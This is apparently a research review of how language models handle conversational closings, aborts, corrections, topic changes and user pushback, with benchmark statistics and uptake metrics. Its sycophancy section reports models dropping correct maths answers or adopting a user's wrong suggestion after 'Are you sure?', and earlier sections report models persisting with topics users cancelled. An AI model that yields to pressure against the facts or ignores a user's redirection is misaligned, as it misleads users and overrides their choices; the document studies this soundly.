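[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%

On aborts in the basic set, the interval for Llama 3B's 45% is about 26% to 66%, well below the 84% to 100% interval for Granite 8B's 100%. The interval for Llama 8B's 65% is 43% to 82%, which overlaps heavily with Llama 3B's.

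Because every model received the same conversations, a paired test is more suitable. Zhang and colleagues used one, the exact McNemar test, for their own comparisons. It ignores items on which two models got the same result and asks whether the remaining items favour one model more than coin tosses would. Granite 8B passed all 20 aborts in the basic set and Llama 3B failed 11, so all 11 differing items favour Granite:

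probability = 2 × (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.001

Six models make 15 pairs, so a cautious significance threshold for each column of the table is 0.05/15 ≈ 0.003. Granite 8B's lead over Llama 3B meets that threshold, but its lead over Llama 8B, which failed seven items, does not (p = 0.016).

The differences that certainly pass all involve Llama 3B. It did worse than Granite 8B and Qwen 7B on aborts in the basic set, worse than both Granite models on aborts in the retrieval set, and worse than both Qwen models on closers in the retrieval set. A few other large gaps might also pass, depending on which items each model failed. A gap of fewer than six items (30 percentage points) can't reach even the usual 5% threshold, and every gap between models on closers in the complex-request set is smaller than that.

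Pooling the three sets makes the estimates a little more precise. Llama 3B passed 45% of all 60 aborts (33% to 58%) and Llama 8B passed 73% (61% to 83%), so the larger model is probably better. These intervals are somewhat too narrow if many conversations use the same few phrases, because a model that mishandles "forget it" once may do so every time.

### Instructions, corrections and the urge to help

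Both Qwen models did much worse on closers in the complex-request set than in the basic set. Together they passed 24 of 40, down from 39 of 40, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that the prompt gives the model a list of details to collect, so it can return to that list when the customer says "all right". But both Llama models did better on aborts in this set than in the others, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

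An agenda may also explain why models sometimes mishandle corrections. In one *NC-Bench* pattern, the user asks for an account balance, gets a figure, and replies, "No, I mean the balance of my savings account." Models passed 85% to 100% of such items in the basic set, but only 35% to 95% in the complex-request set. Moore and colleagues report that models in the complex-request set tended to keep asking for details they already had instead of fulfilling the corrected request. The operator's instructions don't justify this persistence after a redirection, because the model already has the information.

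Moore and colleagues tentatively suggest that models add extra elaboration after closers and aborts because developers tune them to be helpful by giving more than a minimal answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. All six models had been tuned in some way, and their scores on aborts in the basic set still ranged from 45% to 100%, so if tuning is the cause, the details of the tuning must matter.

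Zhang and colleagues compared four models that different developers had tuned from the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Given the same messages, Meta's version softened its claims in 40% of replies, while a version trained on a reasoning model's output did so in 20%. Tuning can therefore change at least one conversational behavior a great deal. Meta's version is also the Llama 8B in *NC-Bench*, so running the other three on the same closers and aborts would test the explanation directly.

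### Replies that pass by taking over

The acceptable actions after an abort are an acknowledgement, an apology, a receipt such as "no problem", a pre-closing such as "anything else?", silence, and a new topic. The list for closers is similar and also includes a new topic. A new topic can be any change of subject or any proposal of "an alternative course of action", so a salesman who answered "Never mind" with "How about a hybrid?" could pass while continuing the sale that the customer had just called off.

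One argument for the lenient rule is that the basic prompt is for an ordinary conversation, and between friends, either person may bring up the next subject once a question has been answered and acknowledged. But people often come to an assistant with a purpose, and an assistant that suggests a new subject at every pause controls the topic even if it never returns to an old one.

Offers of help cause the opposite problem, because neither list includes them. Moore and colleagues give "how can I help you?" as an example of an offer of help and "anything else?" as an example of a pre-closing. The offer fails the test and the pre-closing passes, though both leave the next topic to the user.

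Suppose the user in the sample dialogue had answered the offer to plan day one with "Never mind." The labels below follow the benchmark's definitions. The last two columns show what a coder would record if stopping and taking over were marked separately.

| Reply | Likely label | *NC-Bench* | Drops the plan? | Takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay." | Acknowledgement | Pass | Yes | No |
| "How can I help you?" | Offer of help | Fail | Yes | No |
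| "By the way, have you booked a hotel?" | New topic | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| "I could plan just the morning instead." | New topic | Pass | No | Yes |
| "The castle opens at nine." | Answer | Fail | No | No |

A reply counts as stopping if it doesn't continue anything the user closed or cancelled. It counts as taking over if it asks about or proposes something specific that the user hasn't raised. Persistence after an abort is therefore a failure to stop. Researchers can report the rate of taking over separately and judge it differently for a companion and a booking assistant. They should also keep ordinary questions in the test, because a program that never replied would count as stopping every time.

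*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores speech models in two stages: whether the model takes the right immediate action, such as resuming after an interruption, and then whether what follows fits that action. Here too, the choice of denominator changes the ranking. When GPT-Realtime-2.1 resumed, it continued appropriately 90% of the time, against 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. But GPT-Realtime-2.1 resumed after only 78% of interruptions and Gemini after 97%, so Gemini both resumed and continued appropriately after 76% of all interruptions, against 70% for GPT-Realtime-2.1. Rates of stopping and taking over should likewise both be calculated as shares of all aborts.

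The judge labels each sentence of a reply separately, but Moore and colleagues don't explain how to combine the labels into one score, so replies with several sentences need a rule. "No problem! The castle opens at nine" passes if one acceptable label is enough and fails if every label has to be acceptable. Under the separate marks, it fails on stopping because its second sentence continues the cancelled topic. The prompts ask for about one sentence, so such replies are probably rarer in the test than in normal use.

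### Why turn 4 falls outside the test

*NC-Bench* has no pattern in which the user leaves one topic by asking for another, as in turn 3 of the sample dialogue ("Can we work on my wedding speech instead?"). That turn is neither a closer nor an abort. The nearest pattern is a follow-up, such as "What about tomorrow?" after a question about today's weather, but there the user stays on the same subject. Turn 5 combines something like an abort ("Leave Lisbon") with a request, which the benchmark doesn't test either.

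Using the rules for plain questions wouldn't help. Those rules accept answers, refusals and requests for clarification, but not requests for further details. Turn 4 would fail because it offers help, but turn 6, "How long should it be?", would also fail, even though it yields the topic to the user.

The benchmark's rules for collecting details are more promising. Under these rules, a question passes only if it asks for something on a list the researchers drew up for that task. If the list for a wedding speech included its length, turn 6 would pass and turn 4 would fail. A new pattern could therefore test conversations in which the user asks for something unrelated while an offer is still open. Only replies that start on the request or ask for a listed detail would pass.

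### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, Moore and colleagues had one person label 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The person and Mistral Large agreed on the exact label for 47 replies (a kappa of 0.75) and on pass or fail for 57 (a kappa of 0.90). A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also agreed with the person on 57. This is good agreement for a test that compares models by large margins, though the judge could still be wrong on about one item in 20.

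Only 16 of the 60 replies followed a closer or an abort. Even if the judge matched the person on all 16, the 95% interval for agreement on such replies would extend down to 81%. A single annotator also can't show how often two people would agree. The person and the judge both used the benchmark's categories and list of acceptable actions, so their agreement can't show whether a new topic ought to pass.

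### Larger and newer models

A later revision of *NC-Bench* (IBM's Natural Conversation Benchmarks) adds Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025. The benchmark's code page has scripts for testing GPT-4o or using it as the judge, but it lists no scores. The largest current text models therefore have no published results on these patterns, and the six small models' scores are a poor guide to how larger models would do.

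*DuplexAct*, from October 2026, includes a related test of newer speech models. The user says something like "I see" in the middle of an explanation to hint that less detail would do, and the model should keep talking but finish quickly. On average, the ten models kept talking 85% of the time, but they shortened the rest of the explanation in only 4.5% of those cases. When the user interrupted outright, all four commercial models stopped every time.

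GPT-5.4 judged whether the models had shortened their answers, and a strict reading of "shorten" could explain some of the failures. "I see" during an explanation is also a weaker signal than "got it" after one. Still, the gap between 4.5% and 100% is a good reason to test hints and explicit requests separately, since a model that always obeys "stop" may miss most politer ways of asking for the same thing.

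## An experiment on how models respond when users question an answer

Users sometimes stay on a topic but doubt the model's answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested whether five language models would reconsider an answer when a user questioned it.

They used maths word problems, where an answer is usually clearly right or wrong. Their collection had 2,511 problems with a solution and 2,600 without one. Each model answered every problem and marked its final answer so that a program could score it. Lachenmaier and colleagues then continued each conversation in three separate ways:

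- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The experiment produced 25,555 first answers and 76,665 second answers. The researchers chose the number 36 because it is a plausible size for an answer but doesn't solve any of the problems. When a problem had no solution, they counted a reply as right if it declined to give a number.

On the first attempt, the models solved 85% to 98% of the solvable problems. They did much worse on the unsolvable ones, declining to give a number for only 18% to 45%.

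### Wrong answers kept and right answers dropped

The table shows the percentage of first answers that each model kept. The ranges cover the three follow-ups.

| Model | Year | Right answers kept, solvable | Wrong answers kept, solvable | Wrong answers kept, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Over 99 | 72–73 | 73–77 |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 97 or more | 75–82 | 77–92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 98 | 57–59 | 43–48 |
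| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B | 2025 | 57–69 | 38 at most | 44–51 |
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | 63–92 | 38 at most, after the second and third follow-ups | About 40, after the first two |

GPT-4o kept 72% to 77% of its wrong answers, and Phi-4 kept even more. Both replaced only about 5% to 10% of their wrong answers with right ones.

The DeepSeek model, which is smaller and was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite problem. It kept 57% of its right solutions after "Are you sure?", 61% when the question named the model's answer, and 69% when the user suggested 36. Mistral kept 64%, 92% and 63% in the same three cases. A test with only one wording could therefore make Mistral look either steady or easily swayed, depending on the wording.

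The size of these declines is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In its appendix, average accuracy on solvable problems after the follow-ups is 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral. But counting only the right answers the models kept, their accuracy would be at least 59% and 62%. Both sets of figures show a large decline.

Most models solved nearly all of the solvable problems, so they gave few wrong answers to these. The reported percentages are consistent with 51 wrong answers for Claude and 67 for GPT-4o. Lachenmaier and colleagues report that Claude corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, which would be 6 to 12 problems.

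GPT-4o and Claude each gave about 1,500 wrong answers to the unsolvable problems, but it is more debatable whether these answers are wrong. In one problem, Faye sets out 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and the question is how many crayons she has. A reader could reasonably take the minus sign for a typo and answer 96, which the scoring counts as wrong.

The share of wrong answers that also pointed out something amiss in the problem ranged from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude. These are rough estimates from a classifier that was right 75% of the time, trained on answers labelled by two people whose agreement had a kappa of 0.79. The scores don't distinguish a model that states its assumption and then keeps its number from one that never detected the problem, although the first is less rigid.

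### Why a test needs to measure both failures

A model that never changed its mind would keep all its right answers, and one that always changed its mind would keep none of its wrong ones. Either would look perfect on half of the test. Subtracting one share from the other avoids this:

responsiveness = share of right answers kept − share of wrong answers kept

Both of those models score zero. On solvable problems, GPT-4o scores about 27 percentage points and Claude about 40. However, a model can also raise its score by replacing one wrong answer with another, as Claude did for 20% to 29% of its wrong answers to solvable problems. Researchers should therefore also report how many wrong answers a model corrected.

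Because 36 is never the right answer, suggesting it directly tests whether a model yields too easily. Lachenmaier and colleagues compared how often each model answered 36 after that suggestion and after the other two follow-ups. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. On the unsolvable problems, Claude answered 36 about 200 times as often after the suggestion. That ratio is so large partly because Claude almost never gave 36 otherwise, so the count is more informative. Claude answered 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 problems (43%) after the suggestion.

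The published figures also show how many of Claude's right answers this follow-up overturned. Claude had given a number for about 1,500 unsolvable problems, and after the suggestion it changed 38.6% of those answers, or about 580, to a different wrong answer. Even if all of those became 36, roughly 540 more cases of 36 must have come from the approximately 1,090 problems where Claude had correctly declined to give a number. Claude therefore abandoned at least about half of its right answers. It kept 48% of its wrong answers after the same follow-up, so its responsiveness was close to zero, meaning that whether it changed an answer had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

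Claude corrected more of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems when the user offered no alternative. It corrected 34% to 46% of them after the two "Are you sure" questions, compared with 13% after the user suggested 36.

The experiment lacks a follow-up that suggests the right answer. GPT-4o was correct to reject 36 even when its own answer was wrong, so this doesn't show that it would reject a good correction. Adding "Shouldn't it be 42?" for problems where the answer is 42 would test this, and comparing how often a model accepts right and wrong suggestions would show whether it can tell them apart.

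Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, have found similar problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, such challenges make models abandon right answers without helping them correct wrong ones. On solvable maths problems, however, DeepSeek corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers. This may be because a model can redo a calculation, but thinking again won't supply a fact it lacks.

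The results also depend on the choice of questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only multiple-choice questions that a model still got right after the options swapped places, which removes many lucky guesses. Pushback without any content changed 10.7% of Mistral 7B's answers to these questions. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' experiment, the same version of Mistral abandoned 36% of its correct solutions after "Are you sure?" The tasks differ, but some of the gap probably comes from answers that Mistral had little basis for.

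### Is "Are you sure?" a repair?

Lachenmaier and colleagues describe all three follow-ups as starting a third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects the listener's misreading of the speaker's earlier turn. But someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the model to check its answer, without revising their question or saying that the model misread it.

"Are you sure?" is more naturally seen as a challenge to the model's turn, or as an invitation to repair it. The two are hard to tell apart even in ordinary conversation. Healey and colleagues cite work by Paul Drew showing that "what?" or "sorry?" can be either a request to repeat something or an objection to it.

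The repair label is easier to defend for the unsolvable problems, because the trouble is in the user's question. But a user who noticed the trouble and wanted to repair it would say what the question should have been.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives real examples of students clarifying what they wanted. One wrote "no i mean without using boolean", and another wrote "i mean keep the whole essay" before asking ChatGPT to cut about 300 words. Unlike these messages, "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information.

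| User's turn | What the user treats as the problem | What the model learns | When the model should change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | The model's answer | Only that the user has doubts | If the answer is wrong |
| "Shouldn't it be 36?" | The model's answer | An alternative answer | If the alternative is better |
| "No, I mean without using boolean" | The model's reading of the request | What the user meant | Almost always |
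| "Leave Lisbon. Help me with the speech." | The model's return to the old topic | That the user still wants the speech | Unless it has a good reason to persist |

The entries in the last column differ because users have different authority in each case. Users know best what they meant, and they are normally entitled to choose the topic, but their doubts about a sum don't make it wrong. A model can therefore be right to keep an answer that a user challenges, but it is almost never right to ignore a user who says "No, I mean..."

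The last row is turn 5 of the sample dialogue, "Help me with the speech." It is a second redirection, not a third-position repair, because the model had understood turn 3. A coder who looked only at form might still label it a repair because it largely repeats turn 3. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023) note in *Third position repair* that such a repair can lack an opening like "no" and can simply repeat the earlier turn.

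If the model had recommended Lisbon wedding venues in turn 4, the user might have replied, "No, I mean the speech I have to write." That would be a third-position repair, and the model's failure would need a different explanation.

### From answers to topics

The percentages from the maths experiment don't indicate how often a model will persist with a topic, because keeping an answer and keeping a topic are different behaviours. A model can defend a wrong sum while discussing what the user wants to discuss, and it can return to Lisbon without defending any claim. GPT-4o kept most of its wrong answers here, but in the Netflix test with joined conversations it almost never listed old messages as relevant after a change of topic. That test didn't score its replies, so the contrast only suggests that the two behaviours can differ within one model.

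The paired design does carry over. A topic test that contains only real redirections would give a perfect score to a model that changed the subject at the slightest excuse. It also needs turns that resemble redirections but aren't. After turn 2, for example, the user might write, "That reminds me, I have a wedding speech to write. Anyway, yes, plan day one." A model that started on the speech would be yielding too easily. Researchers could then calculate

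topic responsiveness = share of real redirections followed − share of lookalikes followed

A model that always switches and one that never does would both score zero. The two shares should also appear separately, as in the maths experiment, because a safety line and a shopping assistant may need a different balance between them.

Models differ more in later turns, which is another reason to test beyond the first reply. Lachenmaier and colleagues trained a simple program to guess from the wording which of the five models had written a reply. It was right 59% of the time for first answers and 85% for replies to the follow-ups.

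### Collections of user corrections

Researchers can test how models respond to "No, I meant..." with the dataset from *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023). Balaraman and colleagues began with questions that have two possible meanings. They showed online workers a question with an answer to the wrong meaning, and the workers wrote two corrections that would get the other answer. For example, a user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system says Elsa, and the user replies, "no I mean the name of the younger sister."

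The dataset has 3,305 examples and 6,610 corrections. Each example includes a clear version of the question the user meant to ask. In a check of 100 corrections, 16% had some flaw, and 80% were explicitly worded as corrections.

Balaraman and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and compared its answer after a correction with its answer to the clear version of the question. The two answers matched exactly in only 11.7% of cases, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten sample corrections. Exact matching is strict, since it counted "Ministry of Information" and "British Ministry of Information" as different answers.

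It also counts some answers as failures even though the model adjusted to the user's correction. In one example, a user asks who plays the leprechaun in the *Leprechaun* film, gets the answer Warwick Davis, and explains that they meant *Leprechaun Origins*. GPT-3 responded to the correction by dropping Davis, but it was inconsistent about the facts, naming a different actor from the one it gave when asked directly about *Leprechaun Origins*.

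The same data could be used to measure yielding better, because each example includes the answer that the user rejected. After the correction about *Frozen*, answering "Elsa" again would count as persisting, "Anna" as understanding the correction, and "Olaf" as dropping the rejected answer but making a new mistake. The GPT-3 results are far out of date, and even the small models in *NC-Bench* passed at least 85% of simple corrections.

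In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) collected 795 dialogues in which workers told a simulated robot which of ten blocks in a picture to move and where to put it, and corrected the robot when it pointed to the wrong place. The dialogues contain 629 corrections about which block to move and 635 about where to put it.

People who later took the robot's role chose the right block 68% of the time from the first instruction and 75% after a correction. GPT-4o did so 30% and 41% of the time. Corrections helped GPT-4o at least as much as they helped people, so its low score may reflect trouble interpreting the picture more than trouble using corrections.

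Two smaller models did worse after corrections than before. One of them, Idefics2, fell from 18% to 0%, below the 10% expected from picking blocks at random. A model that kept choosing the block the user had just rejected would score 0%, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether Idefics2 did this. After training on corrections, Idefics2 reached 58%.

### Programs that find repairs

These collections were built around known corrections. To study real conversations, researchers first have to find the repairs. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a program on recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers who described unusual objects to each other. It looked for other-initiated repair, in which a listener signals trouble with what the speaker has said. The recordings had three labels for these signals:

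- open requests, such as "huh?", which don't say what the trouble is (10 cases)
- restricted requests, such as "who?", which point to part of the turn (31 cases)
- restricted offers, which suggest an interpretation for the speaker to confirm (252 cases)

Lachenmaier and colleagues' three follow-ups fit this scheme fairly well. "Are you sure?" is open, the follow-up that names the answer is restricted, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" is an offer, though it offers a new answer rather than an interpretation.

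Using both words and sound, the program had an F1 of 94.6%. But about half of the test segments were repair requests, which are rare in real conversation. The reported precision (93.2%) and recall (96.1%) imply that the program wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary segments. If 20 in every 1,000 segments were repair requests, the program would find 19 and raise about 69 false alarms, so only 22% of the segments it flagged would be repair requests.

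*Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, confirmed that natural data are harder. It kept the original proportions and added a set of French video calls. A program of the same design fell to an F1 of 69% on the Dutch data and 67% on the French. Adding facial expressions, gaze and gestures raised these scores to 80% and 71%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general model not specially trained for the task, scored 54% and 35%.

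| Source | Size | What the labels record | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaraman and colleagues | 6,610 written corrections | The correction and the question the user meant | GPT-3 matched its own direct answer in 31.9% of cases |
| Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues | 1,264 corrections in 795 dialogues | The right block and position | 58% for a trained model, 75% for people |
| *Mm, Wat?* | 293 repair requests in Dutch | Open request, restricted request, restricted offer | F1 of 94.6%, on balanced data |
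| *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* | 378 repair requests in Dutch, 47 in French | The same three types | F1 of 80% in Dutch and 71% in French |

Language models could label repairs without training examples, but the evidence for relying on them is mixed. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) compared model labels with human ones on the Dutch and French recordings and found weak agreement, especially about which turns signalled trouble. The models' labels depended on particular words instead of the context, and the explanations they generated were plausible but misleading.

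Models do better on many other labelling tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. On the seven tasks where human coders agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. All but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with human coders on these tasks. Repair may be harder to label because the same words can start a repair in one place and serve another purpose elsewhere.

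*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) used a label that is especially close to a failure to yield. Two people and a language model marked where an interviewing program failed to repair a misunderstanding. The two people gave the same label 95.5% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.52 because such failures were rare. The model's alpha was 0.64 with one person and 0.47 with the other. The comparison covered five interviews, which is too few to show whether models are good enough at this labeling.

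## Measuring how far a reply takes up what the other person said

When users correct a model or change the subject, they want its next reply to build on what they just said. Education researchers have long studied this kind of uptake in classrooms because pupils tend to learn more when teachers follow up on their ideas. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed an automatic score for uptake and compared it with human ratings.

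### Rating teachers' replies

The exchanges came from maths lessons that 317 teachers in New England gave to fourth and fifth graders between 2010 and 2013. Each exchange is a pupil's utterance and the teacher's next one. Demszky and colleagues kept only exchanges in which the pupil's utterance had at least five words, because even experts struggled to rate replies to "yes" or "one-third". They sampled 2,246 of the roughly 55,000 exchanges that remained.

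Three raters from a team of 13 with experience of teaching maths and observing lessons judged each exchange. They could see the lesson's topic and the two previous utterances. They set aside exchanges that weren't about maths and rated the rest low, mid or high for how well the teacher showed that they were following what the pupil was saying or trying to say.

Most raters chose "high" when a pupil explained that 70 minus 10 is 60 and the teacher asked, "Why did we take away 10?" They chose "low" when a pupil said that the base was a hexagon and the teacher called on someone else. The reply "You got it. That's a good thought" received a "mid", so raters gave some credit for an acknowledgement that added nothing.

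Agreement between raters was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.29. Demszky and colleagues preferred to report correlations, which are easier to interpret and to compare with automatic measures. On average, a rater's scores correlated at 0.47 with the mean of the other two raters' scores.

### How the automatic score works

The score depends on how easily one could pick out the real reply from a pile of unrelated ones. Calling on another pupil could follow almost any remark, but "Why did we take away 10?" fits very few. Demszky and colleagues built the score in four steps:

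1. They collected 259,000 real pairs of utterances from the maths lessons, an online tutoring service and the Switchboard telephone calls.
2. They also paired each first utterance with three replies drawn at random from the same source.
3. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to estimate the probability *f* that a reply is the real one.
4. They used these probabilities to estimate how strongly the reply depends on the utterance before it.

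The formula for the last step, after correcting a reversed sign in the published version, is

score = log 2 + ½ [ log *f*(*t*, *s*) + average of log(1 − *f*(*t*′, *s*)) ]

Here *s* is the first utterance, *t* is the actual reply, and *t*′ stands for the random replies. The score is called pointwise Jensen-Shannon divergence. A divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the distribution of replies to *s* and the distribution of replies in general. "Pointwise" means that the score applies to a single reply.

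Suppose the classifier gives every random reply a probability of 0.1. If it gives the actual reply 0.9, the score is

0.693 + ½ (−0.105 − 0.105) ≈ 0.59

which is close to the maximum of 0.69. An actual reply with a probability of 0.5 would score 0.29, and one with 0.1 would score −0.51. If the classifier couldn't tell real replies from random ones and gave them all 0.5, the score would be zero. The random replies affect all replies to the same remark equally, so only *f* determines how those replies rank. In practice, Demszky and colleagues use *f* itself as the score.

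### Comparison with counting shared words

Measuring the share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeats, ignoring word endings and common words such as "the", is much simpler and did almost as well.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Similarity of sentence embeddings, two versions | 0.39 and 0.45 |
| Share of the pupil's words repeated | 0.52 |
| Dependence score | 0.54 |
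| BERT trained directly on the ratings | 0.62 |

Demszky and colleagues report that the dependence score outperforms word repetition by a statistically significant margin. However, they applied a t-test to 1,000 resamples of the same data, a method that makes almost any gap significant if there are enough resamples.

The two measures differ more in what they detect. On Switchboard, the dependence score rated answers, reformulations, acknowledgements and completions of the other person's sentence much higher than word repetition did. These replies often share few words with the previous turn.

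Demszky and colleagues also tested whether conversations with more uptake had better outcomes. Each coefficient below is the number of standard deviations the outcome rises when uptake rises by one standard deviation.

| Setting | Outcome | Dependence score | Words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths lessons | Use of pupils' contributions | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Maths lessons | Quality of teaching | 0.09 | 0.12 |
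| Simulated class run by trainee teachers | Quality of feedback | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Written one-to-one tutoring | Student satisfaction | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Written one-to-one tutoring | Reviewer's rating | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Demszky and colleagues describe these coefficients as average for an effective educational intervention. But that benchmark is based on the effects of interventions, typically on test scores, whereas these coefficients are correlations with ratings. Good teachers may take up pupils' ideas and also do other things that raise their ratings.

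Experiments with feedback give better evidence of cause and effect. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) showed tutors moments from their own sessions, chosen with the help of an uptake model. The feedback led tutors to make more use of techniques such as pressing learners to explain their reasoning, and the learners reasoned aloud more, but the balance of talk didn't change. Tutors can therefore respond better to learners while still doing the same share of the talking.

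Of these settings, the written tutoring sessions are the closest to chatbot use, and word repetition in them was almost unrelated to the outcomes. In one poorly rated session, the student asked whether "mixture" referred to nitrogen, and the tutor replied, "thanks for your question." When the student later asked for more explanation, the tutor answered, "sure. no worries!" Both times the tutor acknowledged the request and then ignored it. The dependence score matched the student's low rating better than word repetition did, probably because such phrases could follow almost any message.

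### Why turn 4 could score well

Turn 4 of the sample dialogue is harder to detect because its acknowledgement is specific. "Happy to help with the speech!" clearly responds to "Can we work on my wedding speech instead?"

Once common words are removed, the user's request in turn 3 consists of "work", "wedding", "speech" and "instead". Turn 4 repeats one of the four, so it scores 0.25 for word repetition, but a reply that yielded, such as "How long should it be?", would have scored zero. Turn 5 ("Leave Lisbon. Help me with the speech.") makes the problem worse because it names the topic the user wants to drop. The reply "Lisbon won't take long" would score 0.25, while turn 6, which yields, scores zero.

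Long replies also inflate word repetition, because a 300-word reply will repeat some of the user's words by chance. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), a study of the vocabulary that language learners adopt from a conversation partner, uses a monologue by each learner as a baseline. For a chatbot, the baseline could be the number of the user's words that appear in equally long replies to other people.

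The dependence score compares a reply only with the utterance just before it. Turn 4's first sentence would raise its score and its second would probably lower it, since few people answer a request about a speech by asking about Lisbon. Giving the classifier more of the conversation would remove much of that penalty, because the offer to settle day one follows naturally from turns 1 and 2. More context usually helps a program judge relevance, but here it would raise the score of a reply that persists with the earlier topic.

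Very short redirections don't get a score. *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), a software library that includes the uptake measure, keeps the five-word minimum. A model could therefore respond to "Never mind" or "That's all, thanks" in any way without affecting its average.

### Scoring the acknowledgement and the main action separately

A related score makes it easier to divide a reply into parts. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how likely a reply is in its context with how likely it is in general:

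PMI = log [ P(reply | context) / P(reply) ]

They estimate this by training a small network on real and mismatched replies. They call the result "engagement", although it doesn't measure how long people keep talking. They expect a reply that merely copies the context to score low, but under the formula it would probably score high. People usually repeat a phrase because someone has just said it, so the repetition is much more likely in that context than elsewhere.

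For a reply with two parts, the scores add up:

PMI of the whole reply = PMI of the first part + PMI of the second part, given the first

The same calculation can use either the new request or the old line of conversation as the context. The ratios in this table, which are invented for illustration, show how many times more likely each piece of text is in the given context than in general. The last column is the log of the first ratio minus the log of the second.

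| Text | After the request about the speech | After the offer to plan day one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help with the speech!" | 200 | 1 | 5.3 |
| "First, shall we settle day one in Lisbon?" | 0.5 | 150 | −5.7 |
| Turn 4 as a whole | 100 | 150 | −0.4 |
| "How long should it be?" | 20 | 2 | 2.3 |

Turn 4 scores 100 on uptake of the new request and the reply that yields scores 20, so this measure alone ranks them in the wrong order. Subtracting old-topic uptake from new-topic uptake corrects the order. The subtraction also cancels P(reply), which removes the effect of how common a sentence is in general, so stock phrases such as "Sure, no worries!" score close to zero.

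Even the difference is nearly zero for turn 4 as a whole, because the friendly first sentence offsets the second. Scoring each sentence separately reveals the return to Lisbon. Researchers could flag a reply as persistent if any sentence scores below a threshold set with human-coded examples. This would also catch a model that writes the whole speech and then asks about day one again.

*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of students using an AI assistant, classed replies such as "I understand" followed by an unrelated question as low uptake, despite the acknowledgement. Turn 4 has much the same structure, with the roles reversed.

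A classifier could estimate the difference directly by learning to distinguish replies to a new request from continuations of the old topic. If it were trained on equal numbers of each, and *f* were the probability it gave that a sentence replies to the new request, *f* / (1 − *f*) would estimate how many times more likely the sentence is after the new request than as a continuation of the old topic. The continuations should come from the same conversation, since random replies about other subjects would be too easy to distinguish. Guo and colleagues took only about 10% of their mismatched replies from the same dialogue.

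Both scores count whatever reply came next in the training data as correct. If the chatbots in that data often return to old offers, a classifier will learn that this is a normal way to answer a new request. Researchers should therefore train it on replies that coders have marked as yielding, or on human conversations with a low rate of persistence.

The difference would still misjudge some replies. A refusal such as "I can't help with speeches" has high uptake of the new topic, and if the wedding were in Lisbon, a useful sentence about the city could look like persistence with the old topic. When a user says goodbye, there is no new topic, so only uptake of the old one would be informative.

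### Looking for a response within three utterances

Uptake can also be an event that either happens or doesn't. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DELICHESS*, recorded 107 online sessions in which groups of two to five people discussed chess puzzles. Annotators gave each of the 7,667 utterances one of nine labels for its main purpose. For certain types of utterance, Zhu and colleagues then checked whether a different speaker gave a suitable response within the next three utterances. They counted five combinations:

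- an attempt to involve others, followed by a contribution to the task or a move towards a decision
- a suggestion of alternatives, followed by an evaluation or reasoning
- a request for reasoning, followed by reasoning
- reasoning, followed by agreement
- reasoning or criticism, followed by a move towards a decision

This definition is easier to check by hand than a classifier's probability, and it distinguishes a reply that gives the reasons the other person asked for from one that only agrees. The labels were fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.72 on 12 sessions that were annotated twice. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed less well with the human labels, at 0.51.

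A window of three utterances is too long for a conversation with a chatbot, though it makes sense in a group chat, where several people may type at once. Suppose turn 3 of the sample dialogue is a request, and any reply that works only on the speech counts as uptake. Turn 4 fails, but turn 6 is within the window and counts as uptake of both turn 3 and turn 5, because one response can count for several earlier utterances. The model's uptake rate would be 100%, even though the user had to ask twice. Limiting the window to the model's next turn would lower the rate to 50%.

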